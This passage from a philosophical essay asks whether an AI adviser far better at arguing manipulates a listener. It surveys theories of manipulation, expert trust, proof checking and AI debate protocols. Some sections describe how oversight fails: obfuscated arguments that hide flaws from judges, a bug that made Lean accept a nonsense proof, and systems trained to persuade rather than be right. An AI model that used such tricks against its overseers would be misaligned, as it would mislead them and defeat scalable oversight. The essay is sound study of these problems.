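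Real advantages are smaller than this. Even when AI out-persuaded expert human persuaders, most of its effect on people's attitudes wore off within months. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also doubts that being cleverer makes someone irresistibly persuasive. Plato could not talk the Syracusans into adopting the political system of the *Republic*, and Einstein could not persuade the world to give up nuclear weapons. Tarsney adds that it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe on informed reflection than away from it, partly because someone who misleads has to keep the story consistent. These are good reasons not to assume that a clever arguer can convince anyone of anything. But Plato and Einstein had to persuade governments, while the adviser has a whole weekend with one willing listener.

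### Is the gap enough?

Someone who thinks that a large enough gap makes any argument manipulative could reason like this:

1. The adviser could have got Mara to accept any of several incompatible conclusions.
2. So the adviser's choice settles which conclusion she accepts, and her own judgement does not.
3. Anyone who settles what another person believes, by way of that person's own thinking, manipulates them.
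4. So the adviser manipulates Mara, even with a sound argument.

The third step is too strong. If a stranger asks me the time, I could say ten past two or half past two, and they would believe either. My answer determines what they believe, but I am not manipulating them if I read my watch and report what it shows. The second step is also misleading about version A, because the honest adviser would not have argued for a conclusion they thought was false. Their choice of what to argue for therefore depends on the reasons.

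Mara still differs from the stranger, who knows that the answer depends on me, because she may think she is judging the argument for herself. The adviser's warning in version A is meant to correct that impression, so the objection is much stronger against an adviser who gives no such warning.

### Fair terms

A better argument against the adviser appeals to fairness. When two people of similar ability argue, each risks having to change their mind, but when the adviser argues with Mara, only Mara runs much of that risk.

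Tarsney thinks that ordinary rules about honesty rely on people being roughly equal in ability. We let advertisers and politicians present a one-sided case because rough equality limits how much they can gain from it. For example, cheating someone out of their life savings is much easier with outright lies than with carefully selected truths. A far better arguer might be able to do it with selected truths, so Tarsney proposes stricter standards for AI than for people.

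The philosopher Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation is a problem because it sets up unfair terms of social exchange. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks these terms depend on the relationship, so what is fair between rivals may be unfair between friends.

In a 2005 paper that the Encyclopedia discusses, Sarah Buss argues against a more popular explanation, that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. She points out that manipulators do not take away their victims' choices and usually rely on the victims to choose. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. Both points apply to Mara's case, since the adviser leaves the decision to her and people often want an adviser who is much cleverer than they are. If Buss is right, the complaint against the adviser has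 to be about how the two of them treat each other, and a lack of reciprocity is an obvious candidate.

Martin and Strudler give autonomy more weight. In *Much Ado About Truth*, they describe deceiving someone or exploiting their weakness as an attack on that person's autonomy. But the adviser in version A does neither, so this view would not show that a large gap in ability is enough to make an argument manipulative.

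The appeal to fairness does not show that a large gap in ability makes argument manipulative either. A grandmaster who plays a beginner for money may be taking unfair advantage, but is not cheating. Similarly, the adviser could treat Mara unfairly without manipulating her. The terms may also be less unequal than they look, because Mara knows things about her own life that the adviser does not. If the adviser asked about her brother and was ready to drop the argument because of what she said, the adviser would be taking some of the same risk she takes.

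### Arguing with a child

An adult who argues with a child has most of the adviser's advantages. Suppose an uncle persuades his seven-year-old niece to spend her birthday money on a present for him. He says only true things, picks the ones he knows will move her, and has an answer every time she hesitates. Most people would think he had taken advantage of her.

Now suppose he uses the same skill to persuade her not to swim in a fast river. The gap between them is just as large, but few people would object. Someone could reply that he manipulates her both times, but we forgive him when he does it to keep her safe. But he could use the same skill to convince her that the earth goes round the sun, and there seems to be nothing to forgive in that case.

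The comparison is also unfair to Mara in some ways. Adults have authority over children that the adviser does not have over Mara. The niece will grow up and be able to judge what her uncle told her, whereas Mara may never match the adviser's ability.

People also often manipulate others who are better at arguing than they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that children, prisoners and other people with little power may manipulate because they have few other ways to get what they want. A child who nags for ice cream could not out-argue her parents, which is partly why she nags. So manipulation does not require an advantage in arguing, and the uncle's astronomy lesson suggests that even a large advantage does not have to involve manipulation.

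### Teachers, doctors and expert witnesses

Suppose a mathematics teacher shows a class of eleven-year-olds that 0.999…, with the nines going on for ever, equals 1. Let *x* = 0.999…, so 10*x* = 9.999…. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 9*x* = 9, so *x* = 1. The pupils can follow this, but few could say why it is legitimate to multiply and subtract decimals that never end. It would be bizarre to call the lesson manipulation, even though the pupils cannot fully check the argument and a good teacher could probably have convinced them that 0.999… is slightly less than 1.

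Doctors have a similar advantage over their patients, though it is mostly limited to medicine. A patient usually knows more than the doctor about what they can put up with and what they want to be well enough to do, and can often get a second opinion.

Expert witnesses are a harder case because jurors have to decide based on evidence they cannot assess, and may have to choose between two experts. Courts do not treat expert testimony as manipulation, but they let the other side's lawyer cross-examine the witness and call another expert. People have a much lower opinion of an expert who will testify for whichever side pays, although that expert may know as much as an honest one.

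These cases show that a gap in ability is not enough to make an argument manipulative. Someone who disagrees could reply that the cases are special, because each expert has an advantage on only one subject and other experts could expose a mistake. The adviser's advantage is in arguing, so it extends to every subject, including whether Mara should trust the adviser. She may also not know anyone who could check the argument for her.

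That makes a dishonest adviser much more dangerous than a dishonest doctor, but it doesn't make an honest adviser manipulative. Mara may still object to depending on someone who could mislead her whenever they liked. Some political philosophers similarly hold that a slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Mara's objection is different from a charge of manipulation, because it would apply even if the adviser never misled her.

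### Having an advantage and using it

The adviser has an advantage over Mara before they speak, and they use it when they choose an argument, an example or a phrase because of how she is likely to respond. This can be harmless, as when a doctor who knows that a listener is a plumber talks about pipes to help him understand a heart valve.

The adviser in version B, by contrast, uses the advantage regardless of the truth. Klenk's account treats manipulation as careless influence, so the adviser counts as manipulative and the doctor does not. But caring whether the conclusion is true may not be enough to avoid manipulation. In Breakey's example, Anna sincerely believes what she tells Bob about abortion, but still uses her knowledge of how he thinks to decide which facts to keep from him.

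The gap matters here because Mara cannot spot the bad arguments a careless adviser might give her, so much more depends on whether the adviser cares. Similarly, a lorry driver has to take more care than a cyclist because the same lapse does more damage, but driving a lorry is not careless in itself.

An AI could use such an advantage regardless of the truth, even if nobody intended it to. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how hard it is to train a system to explain things correctly rather than just to persuade. Developers can easily find out whether a conversation changed someone's opinion by asking them, but it is much harder to find out whether the new opinion is right. A company that trains a system on simple customer feedback may therefore produce one that tells people what they want to hear.

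### Dennett and his critics

Daniel Dennett (2012), in *Erasmus: Sometimes a Spin Doctor is Right*, held that influencing someone's decision is not manipulative as long as it involves their rationality, so a capable arguer need not be a manipulator. On this view, the adviser does not manipulate Mara in any version, even when they plant the faulty step, because she reasons about the argument all weekend.

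That summary of Dennett's view comes from two critics, Kamphorst and Kalis (2014), in *Why having one’s rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation*. They reply that many things implicitly affect how a person reasons, and that other people can change some of these to affect which reasons the person endorses. For example, an adviser who knew that Mara feels most generous towards strangers after watching the news could wait until then to give her the argument. She would still reason about the argument, and nothing about the timing would be hidden, but the timing might change her decision. Kamphorst and Kalis conclude that an appeal to rationality alone cannot separate manipulation from mere influence.

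They seem right about this. Gorin's politician, who quotes Scripture without believing in it, needs the voters to reason and still manipulates them. But the reply does not show that the gap is enough for manipulation. Kamphorst and Kalis say that such factors *always* affect a person's reasoning to some extent. If taking advantage of them were always manipulative, waiting until a friend was rested before raising a difficult subject would be manipulative. It matters why the adviser chose the moment and whether the timing helps Mara think.

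Dennett later took the danger of prediction seriously. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), he discusses Sam Harris's remark that "a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings." Dennett agrees, but adds that loving your strings involves protecting them from people who would turn you into a puppet, which requires keeping your thinking private. Privacy would help Mara, because an adviser who knows less about how she thinks will find it harder to predict what she will accept. But it may not protect her enough against an arguer who has practised on millions of people like her.

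### Control over the arguments

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna considers whether it is irrational to let an AI's arguments change your mind. Suppose a chatbot gives someone good arguments for lowering taxes on the rich, and after thinking about them the person becomes less confident that those taxes should rise. McKenna says this person is just responding to new evidence.

An opponent could object that people often have to judge an argument by its source. McKenna answers that there is no general reason to trust AI less than people, who also lie and make mistakes. To learn why Gaddafi's government in Libya fell, someone would do better to ask a chatbot than an ill-informed friend, though a very well-informed friend would be better still. Thinking it through alone might give them more understanding. But rationality, in McKenna's sense, depends on how well people respond to evidence, not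 on where they got it.

McKenna relied on studies from 2023 and 2024 that found AI about as persuasive as people. McKenna also suspected that human wariness might always limit how persuasive AI could become. AI has since out-argued coached debating champions. This does not refute McKenna's defence, which depends mainly on how reliable AI is, but it makes the point about sources harder to apply. If Mara can't assess an argument, she has to rely on her judgement of the adviser, and a sufficiently persuasive adviser could influence that too.

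McKenna is more worried about who controls the supply of arguments. The ancient Greek sophists reputedly argued for any side if paid. AI can also argue for any side, and its owners can use it to produce huge numbers of arguments within minutes. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems. Ideally, people would see a representative sample of the arguments on each side of a question. A few companies could distort that sample, even with good intentions, just by producing so many of the arguments.

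Everyone might then reason well about each argument they met and still end up with a lopsided view. This is like version C on a very large scale, except that nobody need have hidden anything from anyone in particular. It would be a problem of power even if no conversation was manipulative. McKenna is less sure about another worry, inspired by John Stuart Mill, that people might rely on AI so much that nobody would still understand the reasons for important beliefs. In that case, Mara would have no better-informed neighbour to ask.

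Rules might not settle these disputes. Suppose a government allowed AI to persuade people only of true conclusions, and only with valid arguments from true premises. McKenna points out that people would disagree about which conclusions were true. Someone who distrusted a new vaccine would probably see a health department's honest chatbot as propaganda.

### Definitions written for AI

Many definitions of manipulation refer to what the manipulator intends, which makes them hard to apply to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests different versions of a website and keeps whichever sells the most. It might end up using tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though the algorithm does not intend to manipulate anyone. Some definitions written for AI therefore leave intention out.

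*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) gives an early definition. It calls an AI's communication manipulative if a person responds in a way that benefits the AI, for at least one of three reasons: the AI has bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person has adopted a faulty mental state, or the person is under pressure because the AI will penalize them for refusing. "Benefit" can mean a higher score on whatever the developers trained the system to do. The benefit requirement is meant to separate manipulation from simple error.

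If the adviser in version A were an AI that developers had trained to change people's minds, Mara's agreement would benefit it. The adviser doesn't pressure her, and whether it bypasses her deliberation depends on what "bypass" means. But she may wrongly believe that she has understood the argument. If that is why she agrees, she has adopted a faulty mental state, and Kenton and colleagues' definition counts version A as manipulation despite the warning. They accept that the definition may be too broad, since it seems to cover jokes and plot twists, but they would rather know about too many cases than too few. That preference is sensible for monitoring an AI, but less so for deciding whether the AI has done anything wrong.

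Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, says Claude should not influence people with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass their rational agency. This probably permits version A, because the adviser exploits no weakness and gives Mara an argument to think about. But the wording has all the difficulties of "bypassing", and it does not settle whether an argument engages someone's rational agency if they cannot tell it from a bad one.

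The constitution adds a more useful test. Something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing a person in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. The adviser in version A passes easily because they have already told Mara about the main problem. In version B, the adviser would have to say that they chose the argument only because it would work on her. In versions C and D, they would have to mention the brother or the planted flaw. An adviser who had missed the flaw would pass, which seems right if the question is whether they manipulated her.

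Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if the technique meets certain conditions. It must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be to someone else, such as Mara's brother.

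Version A would probably be legal, because the adviser is open about what they are doing and does not impair an ability that Mara had before. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent, gives people accurate information and supports their ability to evaluate it. The adviser is transparent and accurate, but a 200-step argument does little to support Mara's ability to evaluate anything. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and being much worse at arguing than an AI is not listed.

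### What Mara would endorse

Tarsney objects to the bypassing clause in Kenton and colleagues' definition because it concerns the process of influence and not the outcome. An AI might be so trustworthy that people believe what it says without deliberating, and they might be better off for it. Tarsney would rather ask whether an AI leads people to beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection.

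In Tarsney's account, a person is in "semi-ideal" conditions for a question or choice if someone has presented her with all the available relevant information and she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is. A statement is *deceptive* if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under these conditions, and *manipulative* if it does the same to her choices. The standard is what she would endorse for herself as she actually is. For example, a fully informed person might see no need to look anything up, but could still advise her less informed self to do so.

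The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney deliberately does not assume that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions. If the standard were what a perfectly rational person would believe, developers or regulators would have to decide what that was, and AI systems would end up promoting their opinions. Researchers could, however, at least roughly test what people believe after studying the evidence at length.

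If a few years and some training would let Mara check all 200 steps, she would find the argument in version A sound. Suppose she would then endorse changing how she lives. The adviser has moved her towards a choice she would endorse, so version A is not manipulative. Version B is not manipulative either, because the adviser's motives make no difference. In version D she would find the flaw. Unless she would endorse the change for some other reason, that argument is manipulative, even if the adviser made an honest mistake.

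Version C reveals a small gap in the wording. Tarsney uses "available" information to mean information available to humanity as a whole, such as what is on the public internet. That probably doesn't include Mara's brother's dependence on her, so the semi-ideal Mara might not hear about it either. The obvious fix is to count whatever the adviser knows as available too.

### When no amount of time would help

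The difficulty is more serious if nobody could ever check the argument. Suppose it has 200 million steps, or uses ideas too complicated for any human to grasp. Then no amount of time is enough, so Mara can never be in semi-ideal conditions, and Tarsney's definition doesn't determine whether the argument is manipulative.

We could instead allow her as much time as would help her. But if she still couldn't tell a sound version of the argument from an unsound one, she would respond to both the same way. By this standard, neither version is manipulative if she would accept both, even if the adviser planted a flaw, and both are manipulative if she would reject both, even if the adviser is honest. More information might not help, because it could include equally impressive arguments for the other side that she couldn't check either.

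One possible fix is to imagine that Mara could follow the argument. This distinguishes the sound version from the unsound one, but nobody can test what she would then think. A mind that could follow 200 million steps might also have little in common with hers, so it is not obvious that its opinion of her family should count as her own.

Tarsney wanted to avoid giving developers or regulators the power to decide whether the argument is sound, even though soundness would be a simpler test. They might be no better than Mara at judging the argument.

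We could also use the uncertainty Mara would reach after years of study as the standard. Suppose she starts out 30 per cent confident in the adviser's conclusion and would settle on 50 per cent after that study, because she would realise that she could not tell. An argument that raises her confidence to 95 per cent moves her from 20 points away from that standard to 45, so it is deceptive in Tarsney's sense even if it is sound. But if the adviser's warning keeps her at 60 per cent, she ends up only 10 points away, and the adviser has not deceived her. This standard is attractive because it implies that an arguer must not leave people more certain than they have reason to be. However, it still treats sound and unsound arguments alike, so an adviser could plant a flaw and escape blame by sounding modest.

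The most promising repair is to change the question that Mara considers under semi-ideal conditions. She could ask whether she endorses letting this adviser influence her in this way, once she knows how the adviser chose the argument, what they left out and how often they have been right. She can answer that without following 200 million steps. She could reasonably accept the influence in version A and object to it in versions B and C. In version D, she could reasonably object if the adviser planted the flaw. If the flaw was an honest mistake, she might still accept the influence, but then nobody has manipulated her.

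This brings back the process that Tarsney wanted to leave out, and a very capable adviser might be able to fake the answers. Mara would need to know whether the AI's developers had rewarded it for being right or for being convincing. But they could tell her that, and no one would have to decide whether an AI has intentions.

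## What would let a person rely on an unchecked argument through their own reason?

Mara can't tell whether the adviser's 200 steps are right, but she can judge how often the adviser has been right before, or whether anyone capable has looked for a mistake and found none. Evidence like this can give her a good reason to rely on the argument. She would still be depending on somebody else, but she would be doing so because of a judgement she is able to make.

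### Judging the arguer

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. The justification is direct if the listener can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. It is indirect if the listener infers from how someone argues that they probably know more than their opponent, and so are more likely to be right. For example, a novice who cannot assess any of the answers in a debate can still notice that one expert answers every point the other makes and never gets a reply.

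But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that the speaker is a skilled debater or a well-coached witness. They are even weaker evidence when they come from an AI that can answer anything in under a second. Mara also needs to hear two experts to make the comparison, and she has heard only one.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Some claims that a novice cannot judge when an expert makes them become easy to check later, so the novice can then count how many were true. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can see that the car now starts. A mechanic could have tried so many things that repeated success is unlikely to be luck. The novice can then extend some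 trust to people whom the proven expert has trained or recommends.

This only works if the novice can get hold of the record and it is on the right subject. A juror, for example, cannot investigate an expert witness. Mara may know that the adviser has been right about mortgages, but that is little evidence that the adviser is right about what she owes her brother. An adviser could also build a good record to exploit later, like the speaker in Gorin's case who tells the truth for two months to prepare for one lie.

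A novice can also ask whether other experts agree. How much their agreement should count depends on how much more likely an expert is to believe a claim when it is true than when it is false. Suppose each expert is four times as likely to believe a true claim as a false one, and the novice starts out 50 per cent confident in the claim. One expert's agreement should raise that confidence to 80 per cent, and a second expert who reached the same view independently should raise it to about 94 per cent. But if the second is a disciple who repeats whatever the first believes, the novice should stay at 80 per cent, however many such disciples agree.

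Goldman shows that this holds even if the second person does not always follow the first. Let *H* be the claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the first and second person's believing it. *Y* adds nothing to *X* whenever

P(*Y* | *X* and *H* is true) = P(*Y* | *X* and *H* is false).

The novice therefore needs some reason to think that the second person would have noticed if the first had been wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that this principle is true in general and says that Goldman's formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. A novice does seem able to learn something from disciples who chose their teacher carefully, because their choice is evidence about the teacher. But if the adviser is an AI, asking another copy of the same model provides little independent evidence.

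Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the difference may be because companies pay for studies of their most promising drugs, but a patient would still be wise to ask who paid. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to notice, and an adviser with nothing to gain can still be wrong.

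*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that methods like Goldman's will not reliably take a novice from doubt or an unjustified belief to a better justified belief. That seems too pessimistic about car repairs, where the driver can quickly see the results. It is more plausible for an argument like the adviser's, where Mara would have to rely on credentials, reputation and manner, all of which a sufficiently persuasive person could arrange.

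### Checking the steps by machine

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from stated assumptions and definitions. A person who uses one does not have to judge the arguer, because a proof that passes is valid even if the arguer is dishonest.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with *n* variables can be made true. Under the hypothesis, there is a constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(*cn*) steps. The model found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a widely used proof checker, of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes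 the hypothesis.

Two days later, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast", though he acknowledged, "I have not verified the proof myself." Fortnow had more evidence than OpenAI's word. Besides the Lean proof, Anthropic had released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof, favoring simplicity over the best possible bound. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis in 1999, were also going to study OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams.

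Somebody still has to judge whether the statement the machine checked is the one people care about. The day after the announcement, Szeider confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound, but did not assess the proof. Judging the statement is a much smaller job than reading the proof, and more people can do it.

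Szeider also found that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Anyone who took the news to mean that computers would soon solve such problems faster drew a false conclusion from a sound proof. The checker did not verify that inference, just as the adviser's argument in version C does not prove the further conclusion Mara draws from it.

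The user also has to look at what a proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how a security company got Lean to accept a few lines of nonsense as a proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. One of Lean's functions for handling text had a logical definition and a compiled version, and the two disagreed. If someone asked for a tiny piece of a text at an extremely distant position, the definition returned nothing and the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text was not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove anything. The kernel, the core program that checks the steps, was not at fault. The nonsense proof relied on an extra assumption that the compiled code was right, and Lean listed this assumption for anyone who asked what the proof assumed.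 Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

Neither a machine's approval nor checking every step by hand gives anyone understanding of a proof. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on an early proof by Johan Håstad, until every step seemed checked. When Fortnow's supervisor asked for the intuition behind it, Fortnow "had nothing." Fortnow later gave up on fully understanding several other famous proofs and trusted their authors and other readers. Simpler proofs like O'Donnell's are valuable partly because they let more people stop relying on that trust.

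Suppose somebody translated the adviser's argument into Lean. In version D, the translator would have to give the ambiguous word one definition or split it into two words, and either way the argument would fail the check as written, which would help Mara a great deal. The argument would pass in version C, where it is sound, but it would also pass if its flaw were a false premise. A checker can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that a moral premise is true. Mara would still have to judge the premises and decide whether the translator's definition of "owe" matches what she means by it, but she might have only ten sentences to think about instead of 200 steps.

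### Settling one disputed step

A second adviser, as good at arguing as the first, could also help Mara by trying to show that the first is wrong. Recognising a mistake when someone points it out is often much easier than finding it. Mara might never notice by herself that a word changes meaning at step 140, but she might see it at once if the second adviser put the two uses side by side.

AI researchers have developed this idea, which they call debate, as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function gives the wrong result. The first defends the function line by line, the second objects to one line that relies on somebody else's code, and they end up disagreeing about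 which version of that code is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

With a 200-step argument, the first adviser could state what the first 100 steps are supposed to establish. The second adviser would say which half contains the mistake, and they would split that half the same way. After at most eight rounds, they would be arguing about one step. An argument with 200 million steps would take at most 28 rounds. A debate needs only one path through the argument, which helps because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version a person could judge may be too long for even an AI to write out in full.

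*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, a human can come to fully understand why it is correct without deferring much to the model. This fits the disputed step better than the whole argument. If Mara settles one step in the first adviser's favour, she understands that step, but she accepts the other 199 because a capable opponent chose not to attack them. In Goldman's terms, she has direct justification for one step and indirect justification for the rest.

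Debate can also deal with some problems that a proof checker cannot. In version C, the second adviser could mention Mara's brother, though a format that allowed only objections to particular steps might prevent this. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran into a similar difficulty when they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could make a series of true claims that were misleading when taken together. Barnes and Christiano therefore let debaters also dispute which answer the claims best supported. For ambiguous words, they proposed saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't choose whichever meaning turned out to be convenient. This is possible with an AI but not with a human adviser.

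### When nobody can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano could not fix one problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that contains a fatal error without knowing where the error is. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to say which step is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know is not prime, but whose factors are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, and therefore has none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could reliably say which one, for any *X*, could find the factors. They don't think this trick would succeed, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether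 a number is prime. They had more trouble with ordinary physics questions, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones.

In their recipe, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the conclusion is true, and has about an even chance of being true if it isn't. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. If the conclusion is false, some of the supporting claims are very likely false too, but neither side knows which.

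The judge then sees a long argument that one debater says probably has no flaw and the other says probably has one somewhere. The judge can see the same thing when the argument is honest, if a dishonest opponent claims to suspect a flaw. The honest argument has no wrong steps and the dishonest one has very few, so the judge is unlikely to tell them apart by checking some of the steps. The second adviser would then be little help to Mara, who would again have to check steps at random. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that they fail only if they contain many flaws.

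An opponent's failure to find a flaw is good evidence only if the opponent would probably have found one. Mara could test this without understanding the argument, by having someone plant known flaws in a hundred other long arguments and counting how many the second adviser finds. Suppose the adviser finds 95 and never objects to a sound argument. If Mara initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or unsound, the adviser's failure to find a flaw should make her about 95 per cent confident that it is sound. The test would overstate the adviser's ability if the planted flaws were easier to find than flaws somebody is trying to hide.

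Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One arguer, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something a person can judge. If the prover's argument has a flaw that neither side can locate, the estimator can give many of the smaller claims low probabilities, and it wins because the prover cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is wrong.

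Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can always win too, but only with a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims make little difference to the main claim. A long chain of steps is about as unstable as an argument can be, because a tiny change in the probability of each step greatly changes the probability that the whole chain is right. So the protocol would probably reject the adviser's argument in version A as well as in version D, unless the adviser could find a more stable case for the same conclusion, such as several independent lines of evidence. Using the protocol would make Mara safer, but she would miss some sound arguments.

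An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which led to an error in its main theorem about hidden flaws. Three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

Debates with real judges have had modest results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that took expert knowledge to assess. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it, a statistically significant improvement. A smaller improvement on related topics could easily have been due to chance. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate sometimes made them more accurate and sometimes less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that debate was not significantly better than asking a weak AI judge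 the question directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

A second adviser does not close the gap between the advisers and Mara, either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study of four games in which a weaker system oversaw a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the stronger system improved.

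### What the arguer can do

The adviser could help Mara even without a proof checker or a rival. Warning her that she cannot check the argument, as in version A, gives her a reason to look for outside evidence instead of rereading the steps. A general warning may not protect her much, though. The quiz takers who chatted with Claude knew that it might be misleading them, and it still often misled them. It would be more useful to tell her which premises are most doubtful, who else has examined the argument, and how the adviser chose it.

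The adviser could also give her the strongest case for the other side. She might not be able to check that case either, but it could include considerations she had missed, and she could use it to test her own judgment. If she finds 200 steps for putting her family first as convincing as 200 steps against, she has learned that her being convinced is very weak evidence here. The test works only if both cases get equal effort, so a different arguer should probably write the opposing one.

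A person can also slow down. The AI in the persuasion experiments lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at about human length and speed, although it also made fewer claims under those limits. Mara already had a whole weekend with the text, so a few more hours may not help her, but a few more months might. In that time she could talk to other people, see whether she still agrees, and start with changes she can undo. Losing conviction wouldn't prove that the argument was bad, since people forget good arguments too.

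Finally, the adviser could ask for her consent, preferably before starting, because an argument that can change what she values may also change what she is willing to agree to. She could set conditions in advance, such as not acting until someone independent has examined the argument and she has told her brother. Patients who know the risks and alternatives do something similar when they agree to surgery without being able to check the surgeon's reasoning.

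Consent may make an influence permissible without making it work through reason. A smoker who asks a hypnotist for help consents to the treatment, but if it works, it does not work by giving the smoker reasons to quit.

### Does disclosure cure manipulation?

If the adviser disclosed everything, the manipulation in versions C and D would end, because it depends on Mara not knowing about her brother or the faulty step.

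In Version B, if the adviser admits to choosing the argument only because it will work on her, anyone who thinks manipulation has to be hidden or deceptive would say this isn't manipulation. But it still is on Klenk's and Gorin's accounts, because the adviser doesn't care whether the argument gives her a reason.

So disclosure reliably ends deception, but it ends manipulation only where the manipulation relied on deception. To stop manipulating her as well as deceiving her, an adviser would have to start caring whether the argument was any good.

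### Moral arguments and the missing checker

None of these methods works as well for the moral part of Mara's problem. Goldman's novice can check a prediction by waiting for the eclipse, but no later event will show how much Mara owed to strangers. Looking for agreement among experts doesn't help much when capable philosophers disagree, and if they did all agree, it might be because they had read the same persuasive arguments. A debate might narrow the dispute to a single moral premise, but Mara would then have to judge that premise with the same sense of right and wrong that the adviser is trying to change.

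Checking a formal proof in ethics does not settle whether its premises are true. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society both have preferences that meet certain standards of consistency, and society goes along with whatever everyone agrees on, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual welfare, which is close to utilitarianism. A machine could check the proof, and hardly anyone disputes the mathematics, but critics reject a premise. Peter Diamond, for example, objected that tossing a coin for something two people need can be fairer than simply giving it to one of them, which Harsanyi's conditions for society do not allow for.

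Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* discusses using track records to find which AI systems or methods do best on questions whose answers people can verify, and then relying on those for philosophical questions whose answers they can't. This is reasonable if the same abilities produce good answers to both. But a system that is good at mathematics may have learned from thousands of corrections, and nobody can correct it in the same way about what people owe their families. One possible test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1700 and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. The people running the test would have to judge the model's answer by their own moral beliefs, which works for slavery but not for questions they still disagree about.

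The obvious way to train an AI in philosophy, rewarding it for arguments that philosophers rate highly, could make matters worse because the AI will learn to write whatever convinces them. Developers could penalise it when it gets a high rating for an argument whose conclusion is provably wrong, in the hope of making it better at being right than at being persuasive. But they could do this only for questions with provable answers, and what the AI learns from those might not carry over to other questions.

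An AI could therefore be honest and well-meaning and still persuade nearly everyone of a badly mistaken ethical theory. It would believe what it said, admit that people could not check its argument, and present the other side as well as it could. On most accounts, it would not be manipulating anyone. If it succeeded, few people might still disagree enough to look for the mistake.

Philosophers do not agree on what would settle a question like this. Metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it can make progress, might eventually produce a test that most of them would accept, or an explanation of why there cannot be one. The view that morality is subjective, and so leaves nothing to be mistaken about, faces the same problem, because people who hold it usually think it is true, and there is no agreed way to check that either.

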